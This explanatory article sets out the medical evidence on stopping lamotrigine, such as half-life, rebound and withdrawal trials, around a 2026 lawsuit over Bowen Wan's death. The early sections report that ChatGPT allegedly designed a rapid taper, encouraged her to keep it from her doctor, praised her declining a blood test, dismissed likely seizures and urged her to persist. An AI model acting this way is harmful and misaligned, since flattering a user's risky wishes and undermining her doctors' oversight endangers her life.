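# Why stopping lamotrigine quickly is dangerous: the medical evidence behind the Bowen Wan lawsuit

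## The lawsuit's allegations and the medical terms they depend on

Bowen Wan was a software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy from her teens and died in February 2026, aged 31. She took 400 mg a day of lamotrigine, an antiseizure medication, which people take regularly to prevent seizures. In the last four weeks of her life she set out to reduce that dose to zero. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, say that she followed a schedule from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On October 27, 2026 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court. They allege that the taper (a planned reduction of a dose in steps) contributed to her death, a claim that no court has yet tested, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Much of the case therefore depends on how dangerous it is for someone who still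 has seizures on lamotrigine to stop taking it quickly.

The public accounts of her last weeks draw on records that are not equally reliable. The parents' lawyers wrote the complaint to make their case. The chat logs are better evidence of what Wan typed and how ChatGPT replied. Teddy Rosenbluth, who reported The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), had the full record from February 2023 onwards. It contains more than 270,000 messages, according to 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a summary of the investigation on the Chinese news site Phoenix. Even a complete log would not show how many tablets she swallowed on a given day. The medical examiner of King County, which includes Seattle, determined the cause of death.

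### Epilepsy, seizures and sudden death

A seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain that briefly changes what a person does, feels or notices. Epilepsy is a lasting tendency to have seizures without an immediate provocation such as a fever or low blood sugar. Doctors usually diagnose it after two unprovoked seizures more than a day apart, or after one if the chance of another is high.

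Focal seizures start in one part of the brain, and what they look like depends on which part. Some cause only a lapse of awareness or a loss of speech, which a bystander may miss and the person may not remember. A focal seizure can also spread through the brain and become a tonic-clonic seizure, in which the person loses consciousness, stiffens and then jerks rhythmically. Public accounts of Wan's illness describe blank spells and lost words, which fit the pattern of focal seizures.

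A breakthrough seizure occurs despite medication that had been controlling a person's seizures, while a withdrawal seizure is caused by reducing or stopping a drug. Neither term fits Wan's case well. Lamotrigine had made her seizures less frequent but had not stopped them, so any single seizure in January or February 2026 might also have happened on the full dose. A change in the frequency, length or type of her seizures would be stronger evidence of withdrawal seizures than one episode.

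Status epilepticus is a medical emergency in which a seizure does not stop, or seizures recur without recovery between them. Doctors treat a tonic-clonic seizure as status epilepticus once it has lasted five minutes.

SUDEP stands for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Pathologists use the term when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and an autopsy, including tests for drugs and poisons, finds no other cause. The definition excludes deaths from injury or drowning and deaths in documented status epilepticus. A seizure may or may not have come first, and often nobody witnessed the death. Because pathologists reach the diagnosis by ruling out other causes, it does not by itself identify what triggered the death.

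### Wan's seizures and medication before 2026

Doctors diagnosed Wan with epilepsy when she was 14, according to Colliander's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. The fullest account of her earlier treatment is 新周刊's *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine New Weekly that draws on the complaint and on the Times. Her first drug was carbamazepine, an older antiseizure medication. She had no seizures for three years, but felt that the drug impaired her memory and made it hard to speak even her home dialect. At 17, in the summer before she left for university, she stopped taking it, and the seizures came back. The magazine attributes the relapse to the strain of communal life away from home. Stopping the drug is an obvious alternative explanation, but the account provides no way to tell which is right.

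She went back to carbamazepine and later, as a student in Arizona, doubled the dose. According to her American medical history, her seizures did not clearly change and she was exhausted throughout the day. In 2021 a doctor prescribed a different drug. Wan reported extreme fatigue, unsteadiness and trouble finding words in all three of her languages, and stopped taking it on her own within three weeks. By the time she consulted ChatGPT about lamotrigine, she had already stopped two antiseizure drugs herself. Her worry about speech also came from years of experience, though medication, seizures or both can cause a person with epilepsy to lose words.

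At their worst, Wan's seizures occurred more than once a day. She went on medical leave from Amazon in 2021, and her doctors discussed brain surgery. Surgeons mostly reserve it for drug-resistant epilepsy, in which seizures continue despite adequate trials of two suitable drugs. Wan declined, again because she feared it would harm her thinking. A new drug eventually helped. Her doctors raised its dose in steps over about a year.

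Accounts differ on how much the drug helped. Colliander, who identifies it as lamotrigine, writes that it had cut her seizures to a handful a month, and the summary on 凤凰网 also gives several a month. 新周刊 reports that the complaint gives a more specific range of four to ten a month, most of which is compatible with "several". By any of these figures her epilepsy was still active, unlike that of someone who considers stopping treatment after years without a seizure, and she had a good deal of improvement to lose.

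In November 2025 Amazon told her it was eliminating her role. To stay in the United States she needed a new job by mid-February, and getting one meant technical tests and interviews in English. She believed that lamotrigine slowed her speech and thinking, and she wanted to be more fluent before the interviews. The deadline helps explain why speed mattered so much to her in the exchanges that followed.

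In 2025, separately from the lamotrigine taper, Wan consulted ChatGPT about an antidepressant. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos of the University of Washington's regional epilepsy centre, had prescribed one, and she wrote to him with ChatGPT's help to ask for a different one at a very low dose. Poolos agreed to the change but told her that such a small dose was unlikely to work. She then asked ChatGPT whether she could cut up the tablets without telling him, and the answer was yes. According to 新周刊, she quartered them and began on a quarter of the dose he had recommended. ChatGPT had described this as a form of self-adjustment that some doctors tacitly accept, but medical professionals interviewed by the Times had never heard of such a thing. The exchange is relevant to the parents' account of how ChatGPT came between their daughter and her doctors, but it is not evidence about lamotrigine.

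### From January 16 to February 14, 2026

The alleged taper dates from January 16. According to the complaint, as EconoTimes reports it, GPT-4o, the model behind Wan's ChatGPT conversations, produced a plan to lower her dose from 400 mg a day to zero over about 25 days. 凤凰网, citing the Times investigation, reports that in the logs, ChatGPT first suggested that she consult a doctor but over several hours came to approve of her adjusting the medication herself. When she said she distrusted doctors, ChatGPT replied that their advice often stems from avoiding risk and may not reflect what would suit her best. According to 新周刊, Wan kept asking whether she could go faster and take less, and each time ChatGPT generated a revised schedule with a forecast of how her speech would improve.

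Journalists have described this plan in opposite terms. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) describes the schedule as taking her off the drug "slowly", while KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) calls it a rapid taper. 25 days may well sound gradual to a lay reader, but clinical evidence is needed to judge whether it is gradual for lamotrigine at that dose and in that patient.

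On January 29 Wan had an appointment with her primary care doctor. Her parents allege that ChatGPT advised her beforehand not to mention the taper. At the appointment she declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level, and ChatGPT praised her decision when she reported it. The Times investigation partly supports the parents' allegation, as it also found that ChatGPT approved of her silence towards the doctor. A low result on the blood test, two weeks into the taper, could have alerted a clinician while there was still time to restore the dose.

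By then she had probably begun to feel the effects. Within days of the first reductions, Colliander writes, Wan described confusion, gaps in time and episodes like her earlier seizures. 凤凰网 gives particulars from the logs:

- She had trouble understanding what she read. ChatGPT's explanation was that her brain was moving from control by the drug to regulating itself.
- She had been sitting on the sofa with her computer and then found herself lying in bed, with no memory of what had happened in between. ChatGPT described this as a "low-power mode" before sleep.
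- She reported another strange sensation that may have been a seizure. The explanation this time was that, off the drug, she had begun to reflect on time, death and identity.

The gap in her memory between the sofa and the bed is the most informative of these symptoms. It resembled some of her past seizures, and losing awareness and remembering nothing of the interval is typical of one kind of focal seizure. Her difficulty with reading is less specific because poor sleep or anxiety could also cause it. These symptoms were ample reason to contact a clinician, but a diagnosis would have required the clinician's assessment and ideally a recording of her brain activity.

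Only one episode had a witness, Wan's father, who was on the phone with her. The Times article, which also appeared in Russian as The New York Times' *Девушка доверилась советам ChatGPT о приеме лекарств. Это стоило ей жизни* (2026), opens with that call, in early February. Wan had just told him that she was cutting down her epilepsy medication, and he had begged her to listen to her doctors. Then she went silent for what seemed to him two minutes or more, longer than in the seizures he knew. The next day she told ChatGPT that she had heard his voice but struggled to make out the words, and then couldn't answer. Her description closely matches a focal seizure affecting language. ChatGPT replied that she need not worry so much about her health. 新周刊 quotes a further answer, which said in effect that the episode was no reason to depart from the overall plan.

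The father's recollection also leaves her actual intake uncertain. He remembers her saying that she was splitting tablets to reduce her usual dose by a quarter, a much smaller cut than one would expect well into a 25-day schedule that ended at zero. She may have understated the cut to calm him, he may have misremembered, or she may have been behind schedule at that point.

In the logs, Rosenbluth counted at least 158 occasions when Wan expressed concern about reducing the drug. ChatGPT sometimes told her to consult a professional or trust her doctors, but most of the time, WPXI notes, it did not, and it continued to reassure her in many of the exchanges about dangerous symptoms. The count measures how often she expressed worry, not how many seizures she had, and many of the 158 messages may concern the same few events.

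The accounts differ on when the dose reached zero. Citing the complaint, 新周刊 reports that the plan called for no lamotrigine on February 12, but Wan appears from the logs to have stopped earlier. In one of her last exchanges, after she had stopped the drug, she asked whether she should resume it and taper more slowly. ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day as well and encouraged her to persist even if she felt unwell, spoke slowly and slept badly. She sent her last message after 11 p.m. on February 11, so by her own account she had reached zero by that evening at the latest. Counting 25 days from January 16 gives February 10. According to WPXI, the parents also allege that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions, which would explain the discrepancy if February 12 came from an earlier version of the plan. It remains unclear whether she spent one day or several without the drug.

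In that last message, she asked about a pain in her head. According to Colliander, the answer was that the pain was not dangerous. A friend whom her parents had asked to check on her found her body in her apartment on February 14.

The King County medical examiner determined that the cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) and, according to the complaint, found lamotrigine in her blood at a level well below the laboratory's usual range. The complaint gives the date of death as on or about February 12. This is an estimate because she died alone, sometime between her last message and the discovery of her body. Her parents allege that the taper led to her death, which a finding of SUDEP neither confirms nor rules out.

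### The positions of the parents, OpenAI and the neurologist

The parents bring eight claims against Altman and several OpenAI companies, including negligence, product liability, failure to warn and wrongful death. Their central argument, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* summarises it, is that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without the licence California law requires when it designed the taper. The family's lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, says that ChatGPT diagnosed Wan, wrote a dose-by-dose schedule and adjusted it when she had seizures. The parents want damages and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT handles medical advice. Their case has joined the other California suits over ChatGPT before a single judge in San Francisco.

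The parents allege that OpenAI put engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards when it designed ChatGPT. They point out that OpenAI's rules for its models make the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm limit, while the restriction on medical advice is only a default that a user can override in conversation. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have been less likely to refuse because Wan wrote in Chinese. The evidence 新周刊 offers for this last point is thin. It cites a 2024 study of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model than the one Wan used, in which 7 of 315 risky questions (2.22%) drew an unsafe answer in Chinese and 2 (0.63%) did in English.

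OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and told the Times that it involved an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day after the estimated date of death. Pusateri said that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, asking for missing context and explaining what to do next, and that OpenAI tests its models with clinicians. He also said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, though the company believes it can help people understand health information and prepare for appointments. These remarks about the current product do not settle whether GPT-4o's answers to Wan were defective or whether the taper contributed to her death.

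Poolos is not a party to the suit, but he knew her history better than anyone else who has spoken publicly about her treatment. He told the Times that, given that history, he would never have considered tapering her off lamotrigine, and that it would have been malpractice for him to direct her to stop a drug that was plainly working. His objection applies to a taper at any speed, because the seizures that lamotrigine had been preventing could return even if the dose came down slowly. The parents' case also depends on the pace of the taper, and assessing that part of it requires knowing first how quickly the drug's protection disappears once the dose begins to fall.

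## How lamotrigine works and how fast its protection fades

Lamotrigine suppresses seizures only while there is enough of it in the brain, and it does not remove the tendency to have them. In an average adult who takes no interacting drug, the amount in the blood halves about once a day after the last tablet, and hardly any is left after a week. The blood level therefore follows the dose almost all the way down over a 25-day taper.

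### How the drug limits a seizure

A neuron at rest is electrically negative on the inside. When signals from other neurons make it less negative, sodium channels open. These proteins form pores in the cell's outer membrane, and positively charged sodium rushes in through them. This causes a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the neuron and makes it release chemical signals onto its neighbours. Within a few milliseconds the channels inactivate, which means they stop letting sodium through and cannot reopen until the voltage has dropped back and they have had time to recover. How easily neurons fire depends on how many channels are available to open, as *Development of lacosamide for the treatment of partial-onset seizures* explains in its account of a related drug.

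Lamotrigine binds mainly to inactivated sodium channels and delays their recovery. In a neuron that fires occasionally, channels are inactivated too briefly for the slow-binding drug to attach to many of them. During a seizure, a neuron fires in rapid bursts and its voltage stays high between spikes, so its channels are inactivated much of the time. The drug binds to more channels with each spike, leaving fewer available for the next, until the burst weakens or stops. Pharmacologists call this use dependence. Practical Neurology's *Pharmacology of Emerging Selective Sodium Channel Antagonists for the Treatment of Epilepsy* (2025) lists lamotrigine among several antiseizure drugs with this property.

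A seizure spreads when neurons that fire too fast release enough glutamate, an excitatory chemical signal, to make their neighbours do the same. When lamotrigine shortens these bursts of firing, the neurons release less glutamate and excite fewer neighbours. A seizure may still begin in one part of the brain, but it is more likely to stay there. This is why a person on an effective dose may have only brief focal seizures and no convulsions, and why stopping the drug can change the type of seizure as well as the number.

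The evidence for this account comes mostly from laboratories. According to the revised label that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved in 2020 for Lamictal, the original brand of lamotrigine, the drug prevented seizures from spreading in animals after electric shocks or a convulsant chemical. Its precise mechanism in people is unknown, according to the same label. A Princeton team has since shown where the drug can bind by imaging a human sodium channel with two lamotrigine molecules attached, one inside the pore and one just below its inner gate. The structure is listed as *Cryo-EM structure of Nav1.7 with LTG* in RCSB PDB, a public archive of protein structures. This channel is important mainly in nerves that carry pain signals, but it closely resembles the sodium channels in the brain.

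Researchers also disagree about which form of inactivation matters most. *Understanding Lamotrigine's Role in the CNS and Possible Future Evolution* attributes the effect mainly to fast inactivation, which sets in within milliseconds. Some experiments on rat channels point instead to slow inactivation, which develops over seconds. Lamotrigine may also act on the persistent sodium current, a small leak that continues after most channels have shut and keeps a neuron close to firing. However, Müller, Draguhn and Egorov (2024), in *Persistent sodium currents in neurons*, reviewed 22 drugs used to block this current and accepted only two as proven blockers, neither of which was lamotrigine. These disagreements make little difference to the timing of withdrawal, because on every account the drug works only while attached to the channel.

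*Lamotrigine Therapy*, a review concerned mainly with bipolar disorder, goes too far in arguing that lamotrigine's preferential binding to inactivated channels explains why long-term treatment does not impair thinking between seizures. In placebo-controlled trials summarised in the FDA label, 3% of 711 adults who added lamotrigine to their other antiseizure drugs reported a speech disorder, against none of 419 who added a placebo. Disturbed concentration affected 2% on lamotrigine and 1% on placebo, and dizziness affected 38% and 13%. Wan's belief that lamotrigine slowed her speech was therefore plausible, though few trial patients reported such a problem and all of them were taking at least one other drug that might have contributed.

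### Half-life and steady state

Enzymes, mainly in the liver, convert lamotrigine into inactive compounds that leave the body in the urine. Several other drugs speed up these enzymes, and valproate, another antiseizure medication, slows them. Lamotrigine's half-life, the time it takes for the amount in the blood to fall by half, therefore depends heavily on what else a person takes. The FDA label gives the following average half-lives for people who had taken repeated doses. The last column shows five half-lives, after which about 3% of the drug remains.

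| Other drugs taken | People studied | Half-life (range) | Five half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 healthy volunteers | 25.4 hours (11.6 to 61.6) | 5.3 days |
| Enzyme inducers: carbamazepine, phenytoin, phenobarbital or primidone | 17 people with epilepsy | 12.6 hours (7.5 to 23.1) | 2.6 days |
| Valproate | 18 healthy volunteers | 70.3 hours (41.9 to 113.5) | 14.6 days |

*Transitional Polytherapy*, a guide to switching between antiseizure drugs, gives similar half-lives of around 22 hours in patients new to treatment and around 12 hours in those taking enzyme inducers. The accounts of Wan's last weeks mention neither an inducer nor valproate, so the first row is the best available guide to her case. The range in that row matters as much as the average, because some volunteers cleared the drug five times as fast as others.

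Lamotrigine also speeds up its own removal. In volunteers who took 150 mg twice a day, the half-life was 25% shorter than after a single dose. This self-induction is usually complete within two weeks of starting and lowers the blood level by about 20%, according to *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of the Newer Anti-Epilepsy Medications*. It presumably wears off as the dose comes down, which would lengthen the half-life a little towards the end of a taper, to roughly the single-dose average of 32.8 hours at most. Five half-lives of that length take just under seven days.

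Someone who takes the same dose every day eventually reaches a steady state, where the body removes as much of the drug each day as the person takes. The blood level still rises after each tablet and falls before the next, but its daily average stays the same. When the dose changes, the average moves halfway to a new steady state in one half-life, three quarters of the way in two and about 97% of the way in five. This timing is the same whatever the size of the cut.

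### A worked example

Take a person who weighs 60 kg, swallows 400 mg of lamotrigine a day in two equal doses and uses no interacting drug. The weight is an assumption made for the arithmetic and is not Wan's. The calculation also needs the clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the body frees of the drug in a given time. For volunteers on repeated doses and no other medication, the FDA label gives an average of 0.58 millilitres per minute for each kilogram of body weight. For 60 kg that comes to 34.8 millilitres a minute, or about 50 litres a day. At steady state:

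average level = daily dose ÷ daily clearance = 400 mg ÷ 50 litres = 8 mg per litre

Laboratories usually write this as 8 micrograms per millilitre (µg/mL). With two doses a day, the level would fall from about 9 soon after a tablet to about 7 just before the next.

Within the usual range of doses, lamotrigine levels are proportional to the dose, so 200 mg a day would eventually give an average of 4 µg/mL. The table shows how quickly the level would reach that average with a half-life of 25.4 hours, and how it would fall if the person then took no more.

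| Days since the change | After the dose falls from 400 to 200 mg a day (µg/mL) | After the last dose, from 200 mg a day (µg/mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 4.0 | less than 0.1 |

Nearly half of the fall in lamotrigine level comes in the first day and 99% of it within a week. In the volunteer with the longest half-life, 61.6 hours, about 85% of the fall would have happened after a week, compared with about 81% in an average person on valproate.

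Real levels vary far more than the example suggests. Clearance among the volunteers ranged from 0.24 to 1.15 millilitres per minute per kilogram, so the same 400 mg in the same 60 kg person could produce a level anywhere from about 4 to 19 µg/mL. Han, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of concomitant antiepileptic drugs on lamotrigine serum concentrations*, analysed 226 blood samples from patients in Xi'an and found a mean of 5.48 µg/mL with a standard deviation of 3.83, though the patients took various doses and drug combinations. *Effect of antiepileptic drug comedication on lamotrigine concentrations* reports that patients on valproate had higher lamotrigine levels than other patients, even though doctors had reduced their dose to allow for the interaction. Contraceptive pills that contain oestrogen can cut lamotrigine levels by about half.

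This spread makes a single blood test hard to interpret. *Managing the Unpredictable*, a review of lamotrigine treatment after weight-loss surgery, gives the usual therapeutic window as 2.5 to 15 µg/mL. In an edition of its prescribing information for Lamictal, reproduced in NDCList's *Lamictal Tablet*, GSK states that no therapeutic range has been established and that doctors should judge the dose by how the patient responds. In the worked example, a level of 4 µg/mL is inside the usual window but only half the level that had been controlling that person's seizures. After the last dose, it would drop below 2.5 µg/mL in less than a day.

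As a rough estimate, if the dose in the alleged taper fell evenly from 400 mg to zero over 25 days and Wan resembled the person in the example, her blood level would have lagged about a day and a half behind her dose. On January 29, when she declined the blood test, it would have been a little over 4 µg/mL. A laboratory might have reported that level as unremarkable. Her doctor would have needed an earlier result, or an honest account of what she was taking, to see that it had fallen by almost half.

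Accounts conflict over how far she had reduced the drug by early February, and the same arithmetic gives a different blood level for each. On an even 25-day schedule, her level would have been between 2 and 3.5 µg/mL at the time of the phone call with her father. If she had cut her usual dose by only a quarter, as he remembers her saying, it would have settled at about 6 µg/mL. Both estimates could be well off for her, but a blood test that week might have shown which account was closer to the truth, especially if there was a result from before the taper to compare it with.

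Her first complaints came within days of the first reductions. By then, according to these figures, her blood level would already have fallen by most of the amount expected from the first cut. The timing therefore allows for the cut having caused the symptoms, but does not prove that it did.

A change in how often seizures occur takes much longer to recognise than a change in blood level. Wan had four to ten seizures a month, an average of about one every three to seven days. If a dose cut doubled that rate, she might notice none, one or two extra seizures in the following week, and she would be unaware of some of her seizures. To know whether a lower dose still protects such a patient, a clinician has to wait several times the usual interval between seizures. A schedule that reaches zero in 25 days is too short to allow that wait at any dose.

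### Loss of protection and rebound

Stopping a drug can lead to seizures in two ways. The simpler is loss of protection, in which the person's existing epilepsy causes seizures again because the drug no longer suppresses them. The other is rebound. Over months or years, the brain adapts to the drug, for example by making its neurons more responsive to compensate for constant suppression. If the drug then leaves the body faster than the brain can readjust, the neurons are temporarily more excitable than they were before treatment.

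If a patient only loses protection, the seizures should return to about their untreated frequency and type. In a rebound, they can become more frequent or more severe than they ever were without the drug, and then settle down. Rebound can also cause seizures in people who never had epilepsy. These cases are the most convincing evidence of rebound because there were no earlier seizures to return.

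By that test, the evidence is good for benzodiazepines and barbiturates. Both strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal, and with regular use the brain becomes less sensitive to them. People who took these drugs only for anxiety or sleep can have convulsions if they stop abruptly. Some of the drugs, including the benzodiazepine clonazepam and the barbiturate phenobarbital, are also antiseizure medications. When a person with epilepsy stops one of these, seizures may result both from losing the drug's protection and from the brain's adaptation to it.

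The evidence that lamotrigine causes withdrawal seizures in people without epilepsy is weak. People who take it for bipolar disorder provide a partial test. According to the FDA label, two adults with bipolar disorder had seizures shortly after stopping abruptly during the drug's clinical development. About 2,400 patients with bipolar disorder received lamotrigine before approval, but there is no count of how many stopped abruptly, so the two cases don't give a rate. There was also no comparison group, and the seizures could have had another cause, such as a different drug, alcohol or lack of sleep. In the two controlled trials, in which 227 patients with bipolar disorder took lamotrigine on its own, adverse reactions did not become more common or more severe after abrupt stopping. Trials of this size could easily miss a rare effect, but they make it unlikely that lamotrigine causes withdrawal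 seizures in people without epilepsy nearly as readily as barbiturates do.

People with epilepsy may respond differently, and a modest rebound would be hard to distinguish from the return of their epilepsy. The FDA label warns that seizures may become more frequent when someone with epilepsy stops lamotrigine, and either a rebound or returning epilepsy would cause that increase.

Losing the drug's protection could have been serious for Wan even without a rebound. If she had gone back to having more than one seizure a day, as in her worst period, she would have had at least three times as many as on the drug, and perhaps more than seven times as many. Her epilepsy may have changed in the intervening years, for better or worse. But the parents' claim that stopping the drug was dangerous does not depend on showing that lamotrigine causes rebound.

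The distinction matters more to their complaint about speed. If the danger is rebound, a slower taper itself protects the patient because the brain has time to readjust. If the patient only loses protection, a slower taper does not remove the danger, as Poolos's objection implies. It still helps, because seizures may begin to increase while the patient is taking, say, three quarters of the old dose, and the doctor can then put the dose back up. This works only if someone is watching for the increase and ready to act on it.

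### Why a patient cannot always resume the old dose

Once a person has been off lamotrigine for long enough, going straight back to the full dose is also dangerous. The drug can cause severe and sometimes fatal rashes, including Stevens-Johnson syndrome, an immune reaction in which the skin and the linings of the mouth and eyes blister and peel. In the epilepsy trials before the drug was approved, 11 of 3,348 adults (0.3%) were hospitalized with a serious rash and stopped taking it. In a separate comparison from the FDA label, 6 of 584 adults who also took valproate (1%) were hospitalized with a rash, compared with 4 of 2,398 people who did not take it (0.16%).

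Nearly all the life-threatening rashes appeared between two and eight weeks after the start of treatment. Doctors therefore start lamotrigine at a small fraction of the final dose and raise it slowly. According to GSK's prescribing information, the link between a fast start and severe rash is suspected but unproven, and some patients had such rashes without exceeding the recommended doses. The case for a slow start is that the reaction is serious and no one can reliably predict who will have it.

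If someone has been off lamotrigine for more than five half-lives, GSK recommends that doctors restart it on the schedule for new patients, a rule that also appears in NDCList's *Lamictal Tablet, For Suspension*. By then almost none of the drug is left, and the person is in much the same position as someone who has never taken it. Five half-lives is a little over five days for an average adult on no interacting drug, less than three days with an enzyme inducer, and about two weeks with valproate. Even before then, GSK advises doctors to consider a full restart more seriously the longer the gap.

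A full restart takes months. For patients over 12 who take neither valproate nor an enzyme inducer, doctors following GSK's schedule prescribe 25 mg a day for two weeks and 50 mg a day for the next two. They then add 50 mg a day every one to two weeks, so a patient who used to take 400 mg a day needs between 10 and 16 weeks to return to that dose. A doctor can prescribe another antiseizure medication in the meantime, but it may not work as well for that patient, and Wan had already done badly on two others.

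When Wan asked ChatGPT whether to resume lamotrigine, she may well still have been within the five-day limit, going by the average figures, so a doctor might have been able to restore at least part of her dose quickly. The doctor would have had to judge how much, because GSK's rule is based only on the time since the last dose, and she had apparently been taking shrinking doses for weeks before that. The decision was urgent because she had lost most of the drug's protection and each further day without it made a months-long restart more likely.

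## Randomised trials of stopping antiseizure medication

About four in ten people who have gone at least two years without a seizure have another within two years of starting to come off their medication, roughly twice the rate among similar people who keep taking it. These figures come from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who stops and who continues, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Three smaller trials compared fast tapers with slow ones, and none showed clearly that speed matters. Those results may not count against the parents' complaint about the pace of the alleged taper, because all of these trials enrolled people whose seizures had stopped, and Wan was still having several a month.

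### Stopping compared with continuing

Britain's Medical Research Council ran the largest trial, which The Lancet published in 1991. Doctors at 40 centres enrolled 1,013 adults and children who had been free of seizures for at least two years, and assigned 510 of them to stop. *Variation in seizure risk increases from antiseizure medication withdrawal* (Terman, Slinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a taper in which the dose was cut about every four weeks and reached zero after around six months. Within two years, 41% of the patients assigned to stop had a seizure, compared with 22% of those assigned to continue, according to a summary in *The sense of stopping migraine prophylaxis*. So of every 100 people assigned to stop, about 22 would have had a seizure anyway and another 19 had one because they stopped.

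About 5% of the patients assigned to stop their drugs stayed on them, and 35% of those assigned to continue did not. Departures from the assigned treatment usually make two groups look more alike than they should, but Terman and colleagues found in an earlier reanalysis that the effect here was trivial.

The drugs studied are a bigger obstacle to applying the result to lamotrigine. A follow-up, *Does withdrawal of different antiepileptic drugs have different effects on seizure recurrence?* (1999), compared 721 patients who each took one older drug (carbamazepine, phenytoin, valproate or a barbiturate). Continuing treatment clearly protected people on phenytoin, valproate or a barbiturate. For carbamazepine, the difference between continuing and stopping was not significant, because few of the people who stopped relapsed. The researchers could not explain this by other differences between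 the patients. If drugs vary this much, we cannot assume that lamotrigine would behave like the average. The patients were also on low doses, with blood levels below the range doctors usually aimed for, so many had less protection to lose than someone whose seizures respond to 400 mg of lamotrigine a day.

The same follow-up produced no evidence of withdrawal seizures from phenobarbital, although barbiturates are among the drugs most likely to cause them. The low doses and six-month taper may explain this result.

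At 17, after three years without seizures, Wan would have met the trial's main entry condition. She stopped carbamazepine and relapsed, as a large minority of the British patients did.

The British trial was not blinded, so patients knew whether they had stopped, which could have affected their sleep, their anxiety and their readiness to report a minor episode. Lossius, Hessen and colleagues ran a blinded trial in Norway, reported in *Consequences of antiepileptic drug withdrawal* (2008). They assigned 79 adults to stop and 81 to continue. All had been free of seizures for more than two years on a single drug.

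The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Indications for and consequences of antiepileptic drug withdrawal* (2006), describes a 12-week taper. The entry is terse, but its figures add up to 12 weeks if patients took 80% of their usual dose for the first six weeks, then reduced it by a further 20% of the usual dose every two weeks. Placebo tablets replaced the withdrawn drug, and all patients received weekly dispensers that looked the same. The researchers excluded people with juvenile myoclonic epilepsy, which often returns after treatment stops, and people with a progressive neurological disease.

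In the first year, 15% of the stopping group relapsed, compared with 7% of the others. The trial was too small to establish whether stopping raised the risk. The estimated relative risk was 2.46, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.85 to 7.08, so the results are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to one seven times as high. Relapses continued after the first year, and 27% of patients had had a seizure by the time they had been off medication for a median of 41 months.

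The Norwegian results are also relevant to Wan's reason for wanting to stop, because some people do think more clearly without these drugs. The share of patients with normal scores on all 15 tests of memory, attention and similar abilities rose from 11% to 28% after withdrawal, though quality of life did not measurably change. Lamotrigine was one of the five drugs in the trial, but most of the patients took carbamazepine or valproate, so the improvement is weak evidence of what Wan could have expected.

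Terman and colleagues combined data from the two trials with the records of 464 patients from American and Dutch clinics, for a total of 1,626 people. After adjusting for differences between patients, they estimated a one-year seizure risk of 32% for those who stopped and 13% for those who continued. At two years, the figures were 43% and 21%. The estimates barely changed when they left out the clinic patients, for whom stopping had been a choice made by doctors and patients.

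### Who relapses

Patients vary a good deal around the average. Terman and colleagues used each patient's history to estimate the risk of a seizure within two years, both with and without medication. The table shows three points in the range of estimates.

| Patient's overall risk | Seizure within two years after stopping | Seizure within two years on medication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 9% | 7 points |
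| Near the average | 41% | 20% | 21 points |
| High | 80% | 43% | 37 points |

The people most likely to relapse therefore also gained the most from staying on their drugs. Risk was higher in patients who had been seizure-free for a shorter time and in those who had seizures for more years before the seizures stopped. No single characteristic reliably changed how much difference the drug made. Age and a history of seizures that impaired awareness seemed to, but neither result held up once the researchers allowed for the number of characteristics they had tested.

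Terman and colleagues also cite a survey in which American neurologists gave the highest seizure risk they would accept in an adult who stopped treatment. The median answer was 15% for convulsive seizures and 24% for other seizures. Only 18% of the pooled patients had a predicted risk below 24%. By that standard, stopping was doubtful for most people in these studies, even though all of them had gone at least a year, and usually two or more, without a seizure.

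To help doctors identify the low-risk minority, Lamberink, Otte and colleagues (2017), in *Individualised prediction model of seizure recurrence and long-term outcomes*, combined individual patients' records from earlier studies into a model that is now available as an online calculator. Its accuracy is modest. Greb, in *Model predicts outcomes after AED withdrawal*, reports a concordance of 0.65 for predicting a relapse, which means that if one patient relapses and another does not, the model gives the higher risk to the one who relapses about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In later tests on other groups of patients, the concordance ranged from 0.51 to 0.71, and Terman and colleagues found that the model tended to overestimate the risk.

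A more basic limitation is that Lamberink and colleagues had data only on people who tried to come off their drugs, so the calculator cannot estimate what a person's risk would be if they stayed on them. A patient whose risk is 50% on medication and 60% off it has much less to lose by stopping than one whose risk would rise from 20% to 60%, but the calculator would give both patients the same 60% estimate.

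*Recurrence rate and risk factors of recurrence after antiseizure medications withdrawal* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large analysis, combined 19 studies of 3,226 children whose doctors had judged them ready to stop medication. About 28% relapsed. The odds of relapse were 36% higher in children with focal seizures, 60% higher in those with an identified brain abnormality or injury, and 78% higher in those with delayed development or intellectual disability. Girls relapsed more often than boys, though only three studies contributed to that estimate. The odds were roughly three times as high in children who, after stopping the drug, had an abnormal electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

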